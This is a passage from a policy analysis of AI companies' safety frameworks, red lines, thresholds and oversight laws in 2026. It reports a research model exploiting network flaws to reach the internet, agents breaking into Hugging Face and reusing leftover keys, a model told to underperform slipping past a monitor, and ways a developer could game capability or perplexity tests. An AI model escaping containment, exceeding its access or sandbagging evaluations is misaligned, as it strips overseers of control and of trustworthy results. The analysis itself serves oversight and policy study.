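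OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets three tiers for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons. The upper two repeat the High and Critical definitions of the older *Preparedness Framework* almost word for word. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, and to record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It also promises to review the document every year and to publish material changes, with its justification, within 30 days. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises a yearly review but sets no deadline for publishing changes.

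Several of the older framework's firmest rules are nevertheless missing:

- The legal document has no explicit duty to halt development of a model in the top tier.
- It leaves out the clause at the centre of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.
- It covers models used only inside OpenAI just "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets round its overseers.

It also never defines an acceptable level of risk, so a regulator would struggle to prove that OpenAI had deployed a model above it.

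The legal document goes further than the voluntary one in two ways. It has no clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model. It also covers persuasion again, now called harmful manipulation, because European rules cover it. But while OpenAI's 2023 framework had four levels for persuasion, the company now calls its work on that danger "exploratory" and sets no tiers or threshold for it.

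There is a reasonable case for having two documents. OpenAI says its *Preparedness Framework* includes practices that go beyond legal requirements, and a company that faced penalties for missing any of its goals would soon set fewer of them. Having two documents does harm when the public mistakes the more demanding one for the enforceable one. It would help if each company marked which commitments in its voluntary policy are legally binding.

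### Changes towards strictness

The most substantial changes since the summer of 2026 have made OpenAI's rules stricter. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company required continuous monitoring during reinforcement learning for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin explains that the system checks every *token*, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, for signs of dangerous activity. Whether OpenAI must monitor a model during training now depends on the model's measured ability, which was not the case in July.

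On 20 September a research model in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network settings and gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). It has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company acknowledged the pause hurt its competitive position. The escape prompted the pause, though, and no written threshold required one of that length.

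OpenAI has also started to use *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They could fix a weakness of capability triggers, which let a company proceed when a poor test fails to detect a dangerous ability. Under a safety case, the company would have to fix the gap that the poor test leaves in its argument before proceeding. If OpenAI had needed a safety case for GPT-5.3-Codex, its lack of a test for autonomy would have counted against it.

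OpenAI's current requirements are less clear. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a company continues any large reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and required a model to pass a safety review before each new stage of use. It said these requirements slow its releases. But it said only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, and it doesn't appear to have published a safety case or a standard for rejecting one.

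On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements that let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire examine its training and safeguards from within. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and that Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests of behaviour. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) calls the four good choices but points out that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged. The evaluators' reports could eventually show whether independent experts find OpenAI's safety cases convincing.

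#### The missing new framework

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because the document, which dates mostly from 2023, no longer suited its models. In April 2025 the company had written that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical, but on 1 September it rated Astra Critical under the old text.

The new version does not appear to have come out by the end of November 2026. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company rated it Critical, one level above the High rating of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI was therefore still using the old levels, and nobody outside the company can yet compare them with new ones.

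It is also disputed who is rewriting the thresholds. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company replied that the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

When OpenAI publishes the new framework, outsiders can check it by rating Astra and GPT-6 Cyber under the new wording. If both still reach the top level, or face equally strong requirements under another name, the revision will have kept the old framework's protection. If either drops to a lower level, OpenAI will need to point to new evidence that the model is less dangerous than the company thought.

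#### Anthropic's new pause

Anthropic has paused some of its work despite having given up its written commitment to pause. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that on 30 November 2026 the company suspended the general release of new frontier models. It also postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks, from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research its successors. Dario Amodei described the postponement as proactive, not a response to a particular danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls these steps voluntary and hopes "to formalize" them over time.

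The pause supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act responsibly without a rigid rule. It also leaves Anthropic free to decide when to resume. Anthropic's old policy tied a pause to a stated level of danger and set of safeguards, so outsiders could have objected if the company restarted too soon.

### The cases together

| Case | Timing | Reasons and log | Protection | Independent agreement |
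|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Just before o3, with stronger models expected | Both, but the log omits some changes | Mixed: stricter for cyberattacks, laxer for biology, escape and persuasion | None named; outside critics objected to parts |
| Anthropic's version 2.2, May 2025 | Same month that the security standard came into force | Log entry | Fell for some insiders | None known |
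| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | After OpenAI had rated the model High | Reasons in the safety report; no change of wording to log | Lower than on the critics' reading | Two outside critics disagreed |
| Deep Think, February 2026 | With the update | Brief replies to questions; no log | Unknown, as Google did not publish its tests | None known |
| Anthropic's version 3.0, February 2026 | Before a declared crossing, but with one in prospect | Both, in detail | Promise to pause gone; existing safeguards kept; reporting added | Mixed |
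| Anthropic's compliance document | Just before California's act took effect | Not a revision | Few binding duties, on a critic's account | None known |
| OpenAI's governance document, May 2026 | Before any model was rated Critical | Purpose explained; future changes due within 30 days | Some duties became enforceable, others stayed voluntary | None known |
| OpenAI's new requirements, August to November 2026 | After its models had escaped | Reasons published; not yet in the framework | Rose | Outside assessments only beginning |

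Three of the disputed decisions fall in February 2026, but they may not show a trend, because critics chose most of these cases. The Midas Project looks for broken commitments, so its list will contain few revisions that went well. The critics are also not fully independent of one another, since Mowshowitz appears three times in the table's background.

The rate of evasion also depends on how many decisions nobody complained about. Suppose, with invented figures, that twelve companies each make twelve decisions a year about what their frameworks say or require. Four evasions would be less than 3% of those 144 decisions. But a company can reinterpret a rule in private, and outsiders knew about the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute only because OpenAI disclosed its interpretation. If outsiders notice only one evasion in five, the actual total would be twenty, or about 14%. The known cases aren't enough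 to tell which rate is closer to the truth. The known stricter changes are also a biased sample, because companies announce those themselves.

These cases show that companies sometimes resolve doubts about their rules in their own favour, and that at least one important commitment was dropped when it looked as though it would have to be kept. They don't show that thresholds are getting steadily laxer. OpenAI has become stricter since July, although only after an attack on another company prompted it to, and it could abandon much of what it now does without amending its framework. To measure a trend, someone would have to list every revision and disputed reading at every company, including the routine ones, and have people judge the old and new wording without knowing which company wrote it or which version came first.

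## How red lines for AI harms can be defined

Anthropic could give up its commitment to pause because it had left itself free to decide that the drawbacks of pausing were too great. A red line is supposed to remove that freedom, but many thresholds called red lines are really capability triggers. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether better safeguards would allow the company to go ahead. Good enough safeguards will get a model past a trigger, as they did for Astra. Anthropic drew a red line when it refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance, because it objected to the use itself and better safeguards would not have answered the objection.

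A red line makes most sense when the harm would be permanent and nobody could tell in advance whether a safeguard would hold. It is also easy to defend when what it forbids has almost no legitimate value. In other cases it may be too blunt. A developer that banned all copying of its models could not serve its customers, because it runs many copies of each model at once. The ban therefore has to cover only *unauthorised* copying, and somebody has to decide what counts as authorisation. Suppose a company lets an agent manage its cloud account without mentioning copies, and the agent starts ten more copies of itself to finish a job on time. Two outsiders with the same facts could disagree about whether the agent had crossed the line.

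### Five places to draw the line

Even people who agree that AI systems must not replicate without permission can draw the line in different places.

| Drawn on | A line against self-replication | When it warns | How outsiders could check it | How someone could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome | No copies may be running that nobody can shut down | After the harm | Look for copies, though they may never be sure of finding them all | Deny that the model was responsible |
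| A capability | No model may be able to copy itself to outside computers and keep running there | Before release, if the tests are good | Test the model, which takes skill and access | Test weakly, or train the model to do badly on the test |
| A behaviour | No model may try to copy itself without permission | At the first attempt that someone notices | Read records of what the model did | Explain the attempt away as a fault in the test |
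| A use | Nobody may set a model to spread copies of itself | When someone plans or starts it | Investigate people, as the police do | Work in secret, or call it research |
| An input | Nobody may train a model with more than a set amount of computing power | Before training | Count chips and measure electricity use | Train more efficiently, or split up the work |

People care most about outcomes, but a red line defined by an outcome does little against self-replication. If every copy of an AI made one more each day, a single escaped copy would become 1,024 in ten days, provided they could find enough computers. By the time anyone could prove that the line had been crossed, it might be too late to respond. Outcome lines work better for harms that a society can survive and repair, such as property damage, where they can determine who has to pay.

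The campaign group PauseAI prefers to define red lines by capability. Its paper *How AI Safety Evaluations & Benchmarks Can Aid in AI Governance* gives replicating itself and making more powerful AI models as examples of what no model should ever be able to do. The group points out that both could happen inside a laboratory before release, so a line that only prevented release would come too late. It suggests testing for self-replication with RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute that divides replication into parts, such as obtaining computing power and a model's weights.

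Scores on the individual steps of a task can be misleading. Suppose that replication takes four steps and a model succeeds at each of them 60% of the time. It would complete all four in only about 13% of attempts, but over 20 independent attempts it would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. A capability line therefore has to specify whether "able to" means succeeding nearly every time or at least once in twenty tries. It also has to describe the environment, because a model might be able to copy itself out of a badly protected computer but not a well-protected one.

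A model that could replicate itself but never tried would not cross a red line based on behaviour. One clear attempt can be enough to show that such a line has been crossed, without an estimate of risk. However, a lack of observed attempts cannot rule out rare ones, and a model might behave better when it detects a test. The line's wording can also leave out some forms of the behaviour. For example, OpenAI's agents used keys that earlier agents had left behind. This would not count as self-replication, but it let one group of agents continue what another had started, which is part of what makes replication worrying.

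Courts and police have long experience with red lines on how a technology is used, because these lines bind people. But because they bind only people, they offer no protection if a model begins to replicate without being asked.

Computing power gives the earliest warning and is the easiest thing to measure, but it is a crude guide to danger. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, after three years a developer could train an equally capable model with an eighth as much, and that model would fall below a limit set at the original amount. Legislators have so far used computing power mainly to decide which models their rules cover. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations, and California's act applies to models above 10²⁶, but neither law bans models for exceeding its threshold.

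A regulator can combine these approaches. It could use computing power to decide which models need testing, use a capability test to decide which of those may connect to the internet, and require the developer to shut down any model that tried to copy itself.

### The Beijing statement and the Global Call

In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a statement in Beijing with five red lines. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao.

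| Subject | What the statement rules out | Drawn mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| Replication and improvement | A system that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance" | Capability |
| Power-seeking | A system that takes actions to "unduly increase its power and influence" | Behaviour |
| Weapons | A system that substantially increases people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Capability |
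| Cyberattacks | A system that can, on its own, carry out attacks causing serious financial losses or equivalent harm | Capability |
| Deception | A system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines | Capability |

The other red lines depend on the one against deception, because regulators cannot enforce a limit on a capability that a model hides. Models may also be close to crossing the deception line, since OpenAI's monitor rarely caught Astra's errors when staff had told the model to do badly on purpose. The staff were not misled, because they had given the instruction, but the monitor would have done little to alert anyone who did not know about it.

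Current models may already have crossed the line on cyberattacks. OpenAI rated its model Astra as Critical, and a model that meets OpenAI's definition of Critical could very probably cause serious financial losses on its own. OpenAI added safeguards and then released Astra, rather than giving up the capability.

Whether this breached the Beijing line depends on what "AI system" means. If it means the model alone, then filters and monitoring make no difference, because the model can still carry out the attack. If it means the model together with its safeguards, a developer can comply again by improving the safeguards, so the Beijing red lines work as triggers. The statement consists of five short principles and was never meant to settle such questions, but anyone who turned it into a rule would have to settle them.

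The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in September 2025 during the United Nations General Assembly, asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement. Its initial signatories included more than 200 prominent people, ten of them Nobel laureates. The Call did not set the lines itself, but its organisers gave examples, which they divided into uses, such as giving AI systems command of nuclear weapons, and behaviours, which included capabilities. One example would prohibit developing or deploying systems that can replicate without explicit human authorisation. Another would prohibit any system that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it.

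The Call was easier to sign because it left the red lines undefined. A diplomat who wanted to ban autonomous weapons and a computer scientist who feared self-improving models could both support it. Governments still had to resolve the disagreements, and at the start of December 2026 they did not appear to have reached an agreement. They had taken some smaller steps, including a hotline, which Amodei welcomes, for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. The hotline may limit the damage after an incident, but it doesn't prohibit anything. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mint describes the accord as emphasising self-regulation, and Trump called it "morally binding".

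Some American legislators want to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and to pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. The permanent ban is a full red line because no safeguard would lift it. A court would still need to know which abilities count, since today's models are far better than people at some intellectual tasks and worse at others.

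### What the European Union bans

The European Union already has red lines in law, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Since February 2025 the AI Act has prohibited several practices, including:

- manipulating people in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm;
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty to the same effect;
- scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment;
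- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of their personality;
- building facial-recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
- inferring people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons.

These lines mainly restrict how AI is used. The act prohibits using software to read an employee's emotions in a meeting, but allows the same software to be used to detect a tired pilot. It also generally prohibits police from using live facial recognition to identify people in public spaces, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person. A prohibition with exceptions can still be a red line, provided legislators write the exceptions beforehand and the user can't add another when the ban becomes inconvenient.

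From 2 December 2026 the act also bans AI-generated intimate imagery made without consent and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The case for a red line is unusually strong here because the images have almost no legitimate value, the harm is serious even with one victim, and a court can usually judge the matter from the image and the absence of consent. People can still evade the ban by running an open-weight model at home or using an ordinary photo editor whose maker never intended it for this purpose.

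The list doesn't ban models that can replicate themselves or help make a biological weapon. For the most capable models, the act requires companies to assess and reduce risks, which leaves them partly in charge of deciding what is acceptable. A practice that people can recognise is easier to forbid than a capability that may be dangerous only when certain people use it.

### Lines drawn by casualties or cost

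American proposals tend to define red lines by the size of a disaster. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets figures for a *catastrophic risk*, and Anthropic used the same figures in a draft federal bill that Politico made public on 16 October 2026. The draft's terms in the table come from CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays the Politico report.

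| | California's act | Anthropic's draft bill, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Likelihood | Foreseeable and material | Foreseeable and imminent |
| Source of harm | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; a model that evades control | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; a model that evades its developer's control |
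| What follows | The company must describe how it assesses and manages the risk | The government may ask a federal judge to block the model |

California uses the figures to determine which dangers a company has to plan for and write about, while the draft uses the same figures to determine when the government can intervene to stop a model. There is a reasonable argument that intervention should require a higher standard, because a mistaken order to withdraw a product does more damage than an unnecessary report. Anthropic raised the standard by replacing "material" with "imminent" and shortening the list of sources.

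Neither rule puts a number on how likely the harm must be. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of causing a million deaths, and another is certain to cause 40. The first would kill 10,000 people on average, but a judge might not consider a 1% chance imminent. The second falls short of the 50-casualty threshold. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* gives a similar example of a foreseeable risk of $900 million in damage, which would not meet the threshold for intervention.

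OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July but caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Both rules cover risk as well as past harm, so an official could argue that the attack revealed a danger of something much worse. California's wording leaves room for this argument, since a risk can be material for years. The word "imminent" leaves much less room. Before the attack, nobody outside OpenAI knew enough to show that the danger was imminent, and once OpenAI had contained the agents, it could argue that the danger no longer was. Officials would have needed evidence in the few days between the start of the attack and its containment, but OpenAI did not connect the suspicious activity on its systems with the attack until after it was over.

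**Many small harms.** If criminals used one model to cheat a million people out of $2,000 each, the total loss would be $2 billion, twice the figure in both rules. California's definition can cover theft by deception if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, but the million thefts would probably not count as a single incident. The draft's list does not include fraud, as Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects. The article also complains more broadly that the government could not regulate a model that might kill only a few people. That goes too far, because the draft limits a power to block models, and Anthropic says it leaves companies' liability intact.

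**A slow loss of oversight.** Suppose a company's staff review every change that AI agents make to its next model. Because the agents rarely make mistakes, the staff let the share they review fall by a tenth each month. After a year they review 28% of the changes, and after two years 8%. No single month looks like an emergency, and the staff gave up control willingly, so the agents never evaded it. Neither rule would apply until a disaster had become foreseeable, and under the draft it would also have to be imminent. By then, the company might have too few people who understood the system well enough to tell whether a disaster was coming.

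Cutting the casualty figure from 50 to 5 would make no difference to two of these cases and little to the near miss. The word "imminent" and the list of sources exclude more cases than the casualty figure does, though the draft's critics have concentrated on the figure. A red line suited to the third case would directly concern oversight. For example, it could forbid a company from using a model to develop its successor unless people reviewed at least a stated share of the model's work.

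### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote the most detailed criticism of the draft, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He sees high thresholds as an old political compromise that recent events have made outdated. Opponents of lower thresholds could once describe absurd hypothetical cases that might count, but he argues that the Hugging Face attack is a real case that any reasonable person would want a law to cover. He writes that the attack "would not trigger anything" without 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

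This appears right about blocking but not about reporting. Mowshowitz was criticising a response by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. In it, Cimino said the draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. He added that a court could halt a company's own use of a dangerous model, which Mowshowitz acknowledged was a big improvement on earlier proposals.

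Cimino defended the threshold by saying that Anthropic took it directly from California law, and added that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". He argued that the burden of proof for halting a model should be high enough to protect against abuse, but not so high that nobody ever uses the power. He also said that the threshold would not restrict the government's other tools. That is hard to reconcile with a clause, reported by CNA, that would forbid every other federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use.

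The draft also differed from what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for in June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes him as writing that the release of frontier models should be "blocked or reversed" if they "do not meet high standards of safety". That rule would let the government stop a model for failing to meet a standard, whereas the draft would require officials to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was close.

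Amodei answered the criticism in October in a public reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, whose nine complaints about Anthropic included the draft. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei accepted that the draft was among the things that "could have been handled better" and took responsibility for it. He defended the company mostly by citing its record, including its support for California's act and his own public call for a power to block releases, which he said had drawn intense attacks.

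He then proposed something closer to his June position. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the five principles for legislation that he published on 30 November. One would let the authorities stop the training or deployment of a model that reached a given level of ability without meeting the matching safety and security standards. Applying this rule would depend on the model's abilities and whether it met the standards, and would not require a forecast of how many people will die.

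Another principle addresses the slow loss of oversight. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next generation, so that people had time to study it. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own models. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would limit a company to about four such generations a year, a 60-day wait to about six, and a 14-day wait to 26. These are upper limits, but they support an objection from Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, quoted by Common Dreams, that nothing in the proposals would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today".

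Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to regulating one model at a time. They argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so companies could continue dangerous work with official approval. This objection counts against any rule that lets companies proceed after passing a weak test, but it counts less against the waiting period, which applies whether or not a test finds danger.

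Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI liked Amodei's essay but doubted that Anthropic would act on it. He said that the company "has to be judged on the basis of its actions", and that the October draft was the only federal bill it had supported. In October, according to CNA, he had called that draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill. By the end of November he was describing it as a bill to ensure that nobody could constrain Anthropic at all. The earlier judgement fits the reported text better. But his proposed test is fair: someone should write the strong bill that Amodei describes, and Anthropic should say publicly whether it supports it.

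### A limit based on text prediction

Red lines based on casualties require a forecast of disaster, while those based on a particular ability cover only dangers that someone has thought to test for. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits based on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI systems had reached a concrete milestone.

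A language model reads text as a series of tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose the next three tokens in a document are ones to which the model had given probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and *N* is the number of tokens, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

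The log-perplexity for the three tokens is about 0.77. Perplexity is *e* raised to that power, or about 2.15. Lower values mean better predictions, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI published its own models' scores for the first time with the proposal. The figures below for existing models come from *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), an article on the business site Under30CEO that relays a TechCrunch report. The article calls them perplexity, but they must be log-perplexity, because perplexity cannot be below 1. The last column converts them into the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

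| | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| OpenAI's latest models | Below 0.8 | Above 45% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | About 0.68 to 0.7 | 50% to 51% |

The small differences in score correspond to large differences in ability. OpenAI associates GPT-3.5's score with fluent conversation, GPT-4's with useful step-by-step reasoning, and scores below 0.8 with major gains in cybersecurity and mathematics. The latest models are less than 0.1 from the top of Pachocki's range, a distance not much more than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

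Pachocki does not know what the new abilities will be and accepts that developers may not be testing for them today. The main attraction of his measure is that a limit on perplexity could stop a model with a dangerous ability that nobody had predicted. He also expects current methods of checking models to become less reliable as models become more aware of tests. According to Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with 'perplexity' as key safety metric*, he wrote that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring improves.

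The limit is not strictly a red line, because developers could cross it once they reached the milestone. One milestone he suggests is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. According to Mint, he named neither a first limit nor a starting date. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that the proposal also does not specify how to measure the milestone or who would verify it.

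OpenAI gave a little more detail on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, where Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far AI may exceed people. InfoCom reports that the company would adjust the limits as trust in safety methods grows, and that its conditions for passing the first one would focus on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly well-intentioned system if it far exceeded what they can understand. A red line based on general ability might catch such a system where one based on misbehaviour would not.

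Pachocki himself says that the measure's scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that the published values come from OpenAI's internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them.

David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that loss per token is difficult to compare between companies because Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. In an invented example, two models predict the same document equally well, each with a total loss (the sum of the logarithms, before dividing by the number of tokens) of 1,000. A model that splits the document into 500 tokens scores 2.0 per token, while one that splits it into 650 scores 1.54 and looks much more capable. If 30% more tokens had the same effect on a model that would otherwise score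 0.8, its score would fall to about 0.62, below Pachocki's whole range. A limit of 0.7 per token would then stop the company whose model scores 0.62 and let an equally capable rival at 0.8 continue.

OpenAI's supporters quickly replied that Pachocki was not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment is easy. They are right that it is easy. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters gives both models the same score, because the document has the same number of characters however a model splits it. Manheim accepts that Pachocki's wording allows for an adjustment, but he still objects on diplomatic grounds that a company that wants a common rule in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why the first version is unfair to them.

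Zach Stein-Perlman's objections, in a comment on Manheim's post, are harder to answer. He thinks a developer could easily worsen a model's perplexity while barely reducing the abilities the developer cares about. Suppose a model scores 0.67 and scores below 0.7 are prohibited. If the developer trained it to give the correct token about a fiftieth of the usual probability, but only on one token in a hundred, the average would rise to about 0.71. The model would then be permitted and almost as useful as before. Manheim replied that perplexity is harder to game than most other plausible measures, though he agreed that deliberate sabotage on a known set of text would be simple. An outside tester could make this more difficult by keeping the text secret.

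Stein-Perlman also asks whether developers could still do any amount of *post-training*, the later stages in which a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems. A limit on how well a model predicts text after its initial training would not restrict these stages, and Manheim agrees that such a limit would be fundamentally insufficient by itself. It could also miss large gains from longer reasoning. If Google's Deep Think update ran on the same model as Gemini 3 Pro, as Google said, longer reasoning may have more than doubled a test score without changing how well that model predicts text.

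Researchers would also keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. If one company abandoned the agreement, or a foreign state stole the methods, the accumulated progress could arrive all at once. Stein-Perlman would rather cap computing power or require delays before companies deploy new models.

He also doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, or will soon learn how. If he is right, developers who had agreed to stop at a perplexity limit would have to either stay paused for years or accept a weaker milestone. Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic suggests that many of them would want the weaker milestone.

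## Who should set and check the thresholds

If developers choose the milestone that lifts a perplexity limit, commercial pressure will push them towards an easy one. An outsider could choose it instead. But companies currently write the thresholds, test their models against them, and decide what to do about the results, so an outsider who takes over only one of these jobs may change very little.

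If the fictional company with the hospital rule had set its trigger at 35 of the 40 replica networks instead of 10, a dangerous model that took over 25 networks would still go on sale, even if the outside laboratory tested it flawlessly and published everything. An auditor would correctly report that the company had followed its rule. Gallagher, discussing Anthropic's compliance document, likewise argues that audits cannot fix a hollow standard. A strict standard fails just as easily if the company tests badly or can ignore the result.

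### What laws and pledges take from the companies

California's SB 53 leaves all three jobs mainly with the company. Companies must disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek penalties if a company breaks its own framework or misleads the public about it.

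*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led by Scott Singer, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Legislators risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The act is meant to avoid both problems by producing evidence for later laws. It relies on companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, because they have most of the expertise, and gives public bodies some power to verify what they disclose.

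A year after the act passed, California has made more progress on trusting companies than on verifying what they do. Singer and his co-authors write that the state still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also treat how much detail a framework must contain as something the state has yet to decide.

The European Union's Code of Practice is more demanding about the form of a threshold. For each of the main dangers, a company that signs it must base its risk tiers on what models can do and include at least one tier that its model has not reached. The company must also justify its criteria for an acceptable risk, apply them with a safety margin, and proceed only if the risk meets them. But the company still chooses the levels, and it could meet the requirement for an unreached tier by setting one far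 beyond what its next model could do.

The code also requires independent outsiders to test a model, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. In Europe, unlike in California, the company's decision is not always final, because the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

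Illinois has an audit law, and California's legislators considered bills on auditors in 2026. An audit requirement gives an outsider part of the testing job, but its value depends on what the auditor has to judge. Checking whether a company followed its framework is fairly easy, and a company with a vague framework will usually pass. Checking whether the company's tests would have caught a dangerous model is harder and more useful.

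The companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A company that dismissed its auditor would break its pledge but not the law. The same is true of the pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI to host *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to staff.

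| Arrangement | Who writes the threshold | Who tests against it | Who decides what follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Company | Company | Company, with penalties for breaking its own framework |
| EU Code of Practice and AI Act | Company, within rules on form | Company and, with exceptions, outside evaluators | Company, but the Commission can intervene |
| An audit requirement by itself | Company | Company, with an auditor checking | Company |
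| White House accord | Company | Company, with an outsider's help if it keeps its promise | Company |
| Embedded evaluators | Company | Company and evaluators, by agreement | Company |

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports making embedded evaluators compulsory through the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that competes with Anthropic's draft. That would stop a company from withdrawing evaluators' access when it disliked a finding. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone "can't change companies' behavior." She would add measurement standards, a way to tell affected people outside the company about a failed check, and a duty to fix the problems testers find.

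### Who could write the standards

Under all of these arrangements, the company still writes its own thresholds. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, sees an advantage in that. According to Gallagher's summary, Ball argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should lead and the law should not prescribe the details.

The history of testing supports him on this. If a legislature had written the usual hacking tests into law in early 2024, before Project Zero showed how much better models did with proper tools, the law would have required companies to use a method that badly understated what their models could do, and correcting it might have taken years.

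But Ball's argument about who should not write technical standards doesn't imply that each company should write its own. The argument is also weaker against a legal limit on how much risk a company may impose on the public, because that limit depends on what people are willing to accept and need not change whenever testers find a better method. Three proposals try to keep the expertise without letting each company write its own standards.

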